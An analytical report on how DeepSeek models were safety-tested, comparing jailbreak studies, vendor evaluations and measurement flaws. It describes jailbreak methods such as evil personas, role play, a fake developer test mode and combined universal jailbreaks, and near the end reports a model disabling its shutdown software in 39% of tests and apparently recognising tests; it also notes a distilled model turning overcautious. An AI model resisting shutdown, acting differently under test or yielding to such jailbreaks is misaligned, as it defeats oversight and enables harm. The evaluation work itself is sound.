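In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues tested 32 open-weight models for Huawei and concluded that distillation brings a "systematic degradation of safety alignment". They ranked DeepSeek's distilled models among the three most vulnerable of 13 model families, based on each model's worst result across several kinds of attack. In their starkest example, one attack succeeded 7.9% of the time on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 58.6% of the time on DeepSeek's distilled version. They name Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the original, but DeepSeek lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues used the correct Llama model in a similar comparison, and their judge also found the original safer more often than the distilled version.

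This is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek's distillation weakened the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter model. Such weakening does not explain the 8B model's failures, because the base version of Llama had no safety training to lose. Differences in starting models also complicate other studies. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and found that the safety score on one test fell from 80% to 20% for distilled models. But they compared DeepSeek's smallest distilled model with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, while DeepSeek had started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The distilled models did better on privacy, leaking personal data 49.7% of the time under one attack, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models.

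*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) provides a clearer before-and-after test. The researchers used distillation to try to make models refuse jailbreaks in many languages, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% in a Llama 2 model, by 6.8 points in a Gemma model and by 0.9 points in a Qwen model.

But distillation can also make a model much safer, and the best example is the 8B model itself. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues told R1 to refuse harmful requests, collected 15,000 of its refusals with the reasoning that led to them, and fine-tuned the 8B model on these. Its average score for complying with StrongREJECT's plain requests fell from 0.36 to 0.00. Under the two jailbreak methods, it fell from 0.71 to 0.25 and from 0.63 to 0.01. The model solved as many AIME problems as before, but it became overcautious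 and fully answered only 56.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 90.8%.

DeepSeek had used the same basic method, fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning. The main difference was the examples, which suggests that the 8B model is weak largely because DeepSeek's 800,000 samples taught it too little about refusing. Good examples may not remove the problem entirely. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested combinations of seven teacher models and six student models, and found that students trained on safety reasoning still tended to produce some unsafe answers.

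### Whether reasoning weakens safety

The evidence on reasoning is more divided. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) compared three reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models, using 35 attack tests of seven types. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. They succeeded less often against R1 (34.9%) than against V3 (39.1%), the opposite of what DeepSeek found in its own jailbreak test.

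R1's advantage over V3 depends on the mix of attacks. R1 failed 81.5% of the time against an automated attack that improves its prompts in steps, while V3 failed only 3.7% of the time. But R1 never produced a kind of malicious web code that V3 produced in 37.2% of attempts. On role-play jailbreaks, the most common kind in Qualys's list, both failed about 26% of the time. Role play accounted for 17 of the 35 tests and the stepwise attack for only one. Weighting all seven attack types equally raises R1's average failure rate to 46.7% and lowers V3's to 38.2%. It also erases the small lead of the reasoning models as a group, which then average 45.1%, against 44.4% for the other models. The study is therefore weak evidence that reasoning protects a model.

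Turning reasoning off in a single model is a more direct test. When Jiang and colleagues forced the 8B model to answer without reasoning, unsafe responses fell from 53.4% to 0.3% on StrongREJECT and from 51.2% to 3.2% on WildJailbreak. Some of this drop is automatic, because the judge had no reasoning to mark. But unsafe final answers were common across the family when the models did reason, so the answers must have improved too. The 8B model has evidently learned to refuse, but its reasoning often leads it not to. Making it reason for longer also reduced unsafe responses on StrongREJECT, but only to 38.7%.

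Alibaba's Qwen3-8B shows a similar pattern. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), it responded safely to 75.6% of jailbreaks with reasoning off and 52.0% with reasoning on.

Reasoning does not have this effect in every model. The three safest models in Li and colleagues' ranking all reason before they answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested recent flagship models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found that more reasoning generally made them harder to jailbreak. It attributes this to the model having more chances to notice a manipulative prompt and apply its safety policies. That only works if the developer has trained the model to apply such policies.

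## Other security companies' DeepSeek tests and how far to trust vendors' evaluations

Several other security companies published tests of DeepSeek's models in the weeks after R1's release. The two that gave a failure rate for jailbreaks reported 91% and 100%, well above Qualys's 58%.

### The tests of early 2025

The first of these tests came from KELA, a company that monitors cybercrime, whose *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) is dated 27 January, a week after the model's release. Meyer (2025) reported in *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* that KELA's researchers had got R1 to help with ransomware and give detailed instructions for toxins and explosives. One of their methods, similar to several on Qualys's list, gives the model an "evil" persona, and KELA noted that OpenAI had already patched its recent models against it. KELA also objected that R1 shows users its reasoning, which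 makes it easier to work out what will get past its safety training. KELA demonstrated these problems but gave no failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call such work an "existence proof", which can reveal a problem without measuring how common it is.

Cisco tested R1 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. Fortune (2025) dates their report to Friday 31 January, the same day as Qualys's post. They picked 50 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests at random and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. It found one for all 50 on R1, for less than $50 in total. The team used software to detect refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. Among the other models, OpenAI's o1-preview was the most resistant, with jailbreaks working for 26% of requests, and the rest ranged from 36% to 96%, according to SecurityWeek. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks,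 research claims* reported that the 96% was for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also tested a distilled model. When the model's first answer gave only general information about malware, the team pressed it with follow-up prompts.

AppSOC, a start-up that has since become PointGuard AI, released its results on 11 February, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Security Testers Uncover ‘Pandora’s Box’ of Cyberthreats*. AppSOC's *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model* gives failure rates of 91% for jailbreaks, 86% for prompt injection and 93% for requests to write malware. ITPro Today (2025) reported 6,400 tests. On its report page, *DeepSeek-R1 LLM Security Testing*, AppSOC describes the model only as "a version of" R1 and warns that other versions may give different results.

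| Tester | Model | Size of test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | R1 | Not given | Remarks on OpenAI's models | No failure rate |
| Qualys | The 8B model | 885 jailbreak attempts | None | 58% |
| Cisco | R1 | 50 HarmBench requests | o1-preview 26%, Llama 3.1 405B 96%, others in between | 100% |
| AppSOC | "A version of" R1 | 6,400 tests of all kinds | None | 91% for jailbreaks |

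AppSOC's figures differ between two accounts. In *DeepSeek AI Fails Multiple Security Tests, Raising Red Flag for Businesses*, Montalbano reports a failure rate of 98.8% for malware and a median of around 46% across the categories with poor results. But AppSOC's own post lists six of those categories with rates of 68% or more, which would put the median far above 46%. The two sets of figures can't come from the same scoring of the same tests, and neither account explains the difference.

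AppSOC tested R1 again in March, using the copy that Microsoft hosts on Azure. Information Security Buzz reported that the model failed 57.1% of prompt injection tests with Microsoft's filters off and 40% with them on. The failure rate for "supply chain" risks was 5.8% with the filters off, compared with 72% in AppSOC's February post. AppSOC probably used the term for two different risks. In February it linked the term to the unclear origins of R1's training data, while in March it tested whether the model recommended unsafe software packages.

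Despite these changes, AppSOC's overall risk score hardly moved. It was 8.3 out of 10 in February. In March, it was 8.4 without filters and 8.3 with them. The score includes a compliance component, which AppSOC set at 9.0 in February partly because R1's publisher is in China. That component would stay high no matter how safely the model answered.

### Why 58%, 91% and 100% do not form a ranking

Qualys tested a model less than 1/80 the size of R1, and AppSOC does not say which version it tested. Even if all three companies had tested the same model, their percentages would measure different things.

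Cisco counted the share of requests for which its program found at least one working jailbreak. Qualys counted the share of single attempts that worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

At Qualys's rate of 58%, five independent attempts would have a 98.7% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, but counting by request instead of by attempt could still raise Qualys's rate considerably. Its 885 attempts average about 49 for each of the 18 jailbreak types, so it may have tried the same 49 or so requests with every type. If so, the share of requests that at least one type unlocked must be at least 58%, because the best type must do at least as well as the average. That share would probably be much closer to Cisco's 100%.

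Chouldechova and colleagues showed the effect without using a jailbreak. An earlier study had found that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts when one response was sampled per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt, with more random word selection, and their judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the prompts. The earlier study used a different judge, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

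The judge can also distort a comparison when everything else is the same. In another of their examples, two models give bad answers half the time, and the judge scores 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates of bad answers are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each model. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) provides a real case, in which two judges scored the same 14,560 runs of a DeepSeek agent. They nearly agreed on how many attacks fully succeeded, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but when partial compliance also counted, the rates were 7.6% and 12.6%.

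AppSOC does not explain how it counted successes or who judged them, so it is unclear which of the other two figures is more comparable to its 91%.

### How the press reported Qualys's result

News stories usually mentioned in the text, but not in the headline, that Qualys had tested a small distilled model. In *DeepSeek-R1 LLM Fails Over Half of Jailbreak Attacks in Security Analysis*, an article for the news site Hackread, Ahmed names the 8B variant in the first sentence but by the end attributes the failures to "DeepSeek-R1" and calls it risky for businesses. On 6 February, Information Security Buzz mentioned the 8B variant once and then wrote that Qualys had tested "the DeepSeek-R1 model".

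Information Security Buzz also quoted two outside experts, but both were executives at other security companies, Acuvity and SlashNext. Satyam Sinha of Acuvity usefully noted that all models are prone to such attacks to some degree. The SlashNext executive, whom Ahmed also quoted, recommended "AI-powered" detection systems.

On 11 March, CXO Insight Middle East's *DeepSeek fails 58% of the jailbreak tests by Qualys TotalAI* (2025) and MEA Tech Watch's *DeepSeek Fails 58% of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (2025) carried the same text, evidently a press release. The first sentence describes the model correctly, but the next calls it "the DeepSeek model". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Fails 58% of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* is a rewritten version that keeps "8B" but omits "distilled", so a reader could easily mistake the 8B model for a smaller version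 of R1 that DeepSeek had trained in the same way.

The coverage added some results that Bachwani's post left out. Ahmed, who had seen more detailed data from Qualys, reports that some jailbreak types worked better than others and names five of the stronger types and four of the weaker ones. This supports the suspicion that the model's failures cluster by type.

The March release includes pass rates for four of the 16 KB categories. The model passed 8% of the tests on misalignment, 13% of those on controversial topics, 21% of those on factual inconsistencies and all of those on sexual content. The first three were its worst categories and sexual content was its best, so it failed at most 79% of the tests in any other category.

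That limit allows a better estimate of how much of the 61% failure rate comes from poor quality and reliability rather than harmful answers. If Qualys spread its tests evenly, as assumed above, the five quality and reliability categories account for at most about 227 of the 544 failures. At least 316 must then come from the 613 tests of harmful content and privacy, a failure rate of 52% or more. Without the release, the minimum rate was 43%. About 48 of the 316 were answers on controversial topics, which may have been one-sided without being dangerous.

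### The vendors' commercial interest

Each of these companies had something to gain from an alarming result. Bachwani's post presents TotalAI as the way to manage the risks it describes, and ends by offering a trial. Cisco used a method similar to the one in its AI Defense product and concluded that businesses need "third-party guardrails". Each of AppSOC's three recommendations begins by advising readers to use its own platform "or equivalent tools". DeepSeek was also widely discussed in technology that week, so a test with its name in the headline could reach many people who had never heard of TotalAI.

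Financial auditing has rules for this kind of problem. The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite this law to argue that AI evaluators should not sell remedies or advice to the companies they evaluate. They work for organisations in the evaluation field themselves. They also warn about letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that wanted a top rating for risky securities could go from one rating agency to another until they got it.

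DeepSeek did not pay for the test, so Qualys had no reason to be lenient. Qualys sells to the companies that might use the model, and the more dangerous they think it is, the more they need a scanner. A rule against selling remedies to the developer would not have applied here. Qualys's incentive probably biases results towards high failure rates, even if nobody falsifies them. A vendor can choose which model to test, which prompts to use and how strict to make the judge, and it can decide not to publish if the model does well.

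However, Cisco and Qualys published their results only 11 days after R1's release, when companies were already deciding whether to let their staff use it. DeepSeek's own jailbreak results came later, since they include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February. Someone choosing a model at the start of February had few other tests to go on.

A commercial interest also doesn't make a result false. DeepSeek had an interest in reporting a low rate of unsafe answers for R1, but *DeepSeek-R1*, its paper on the model, reports unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreaks without the risk control system. When a developer and companies with the opposite interest agree that a model is easy to jailbreak, the finding is probably right.

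Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later reached a similar result. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak tests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI sells nothing, but it is not neutral either. The US commerce secretary responded to the findings by calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so its comparison with closed models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4 may have the same flaw as DeepSeek's own comparison, with filters on only one side.

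Readers can judge a vendor's test better by what they can check than by who paid for it. Cisco and Qualys had similar interests and published on the same day, but Cisco took its requests from a public collection and ran the same test on other companies' models. Its results show, though Cisco did not emphasise it, that Llama 3.1 405B did little better than R1, resisting only two of the 50 requests while R1 resisted none. That gap could easily be chance, since a model that fails 93% of such requests on average would still occasionally fail all 50. The o1-preview model did clearly better than both, resisting 37.

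The baseline also undermines Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", because Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly and Meta had not trained it that way. Some readers made a similar point in the comments under Cisco's post. Qualys's figures do not allow this kind of comparison. But Cisco's post does not identify the 50 requests or describe the search program in enough detail for others to repeat the test, and one reader asked for this information.

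Publishing prompts also lets others check whether they are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the published prompts from a well-known jailbreak study and found that many were harmless, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's policy on political activities, only one clearly did. Qualys's KB test also has categories for sexual content and controversial topics, but outsiders can't check whether its questions have the same fault.

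Some remedies would be easy for a vendor to adopt. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a test measures and reporting the judge's accuracy for each model and jailbreak method. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a finding should apply only to the version tested, and not to "an AI developer, model family, or product brand in the abstract". Qualys's headline breaks that rule, but the security company CrowdStrike followed it in a November 2025 test of code generated by DeepSeek. CrowdStrike specified in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that it tested the full R1, not a distilled version, and without any outside filter.

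Disclosure is another partial remedy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes AEF-1, a set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Qualys's interest was obvious to anyone who read its post to the end, but less so to people who saw the 58% figure in a news story.

Kalkar and colleagues want to go further by having AI companies pay into a common fund, with a separate administrator choosing the evaluators. This would keep developers from picking lenient testers, but it would not stop a vendor from testing a free model on its own initiative. New laws are also unlikely to cover a model like the 8B one. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but only for large frontier developers and catastrophic risks.

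### Later tests of DeepSeek's models

Cisco published a study of eight open-weight models in November 2025. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), also from Cisco, found that closed models ranked differently under single-prompt attacks than under attacks spread over several turns. Even one team's comparison can therefore depend on the style of attack.

DeepSeek's newer models vary a good deal in how easily they can be jailbroken, so a result reported only for "DeepSeek" is ambiguous. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% of the time against its variant V3.2-Speciale.

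*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports a May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the non-profit FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three jailbreak methods succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One was a public prompt written for V3.2, which worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. It pretends to put the model in a developer's test mode, an idea already on Qualys's list in January 2025. The team used DeepSeek's official API, so any filter DeepSeek runs there did not stop the attacks.

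FAR.AI does not sell a scanner, yet its rates are as alarming as the vendors'. Like Bachwani's post, its post is weakened by leaving out the number of requests and any rival model's score. Another independent group, Neo Research, did compare models. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, a three-year-old role-play jailbreak worked on V4 Pro but failed against two other Chinese models, Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6. This suggests developers can train a model to resist the kind of attack that dominated Qualys's test.

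In July 2026, FAR.AI tried a different measure, the cost of finding a jailbreak that an attacker can reuse. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The team split known jailbreaks into 67 components and tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. It found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one this way, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000.

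This measure avoids a weakness of the average failure rate. An attacker needs only one reliable jailbreak, so a model that resists most types but always fails against one is cheap to misuse, however low its average failure rate. The costs still depend on FAR.AI's set of components, which leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Of the 500 combinations that experts chose for Grok 4.5, 385 were universal. DeepSeek was not among the four developers whose current models FAR.AI compared at launch.

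The most recent independent test was in October 2026, when Fangcun, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several of them, including scenarios that involved blackmail or dangerous tools. But when warned of a coming shutdown, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

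Fangcun stated that DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access, the kind of disclosure AEF-1 asks for. Fangcun mainly tested how the model behaves as an agent, so its results do not show whether DeepSeek has fixed the jailbreaks that worked on V4-Pro. According to a November 2026 report, attackers had used a jailbroken DeepSeek agent against a telecom company. Fangcun also cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and it may act differently in ordinary use.
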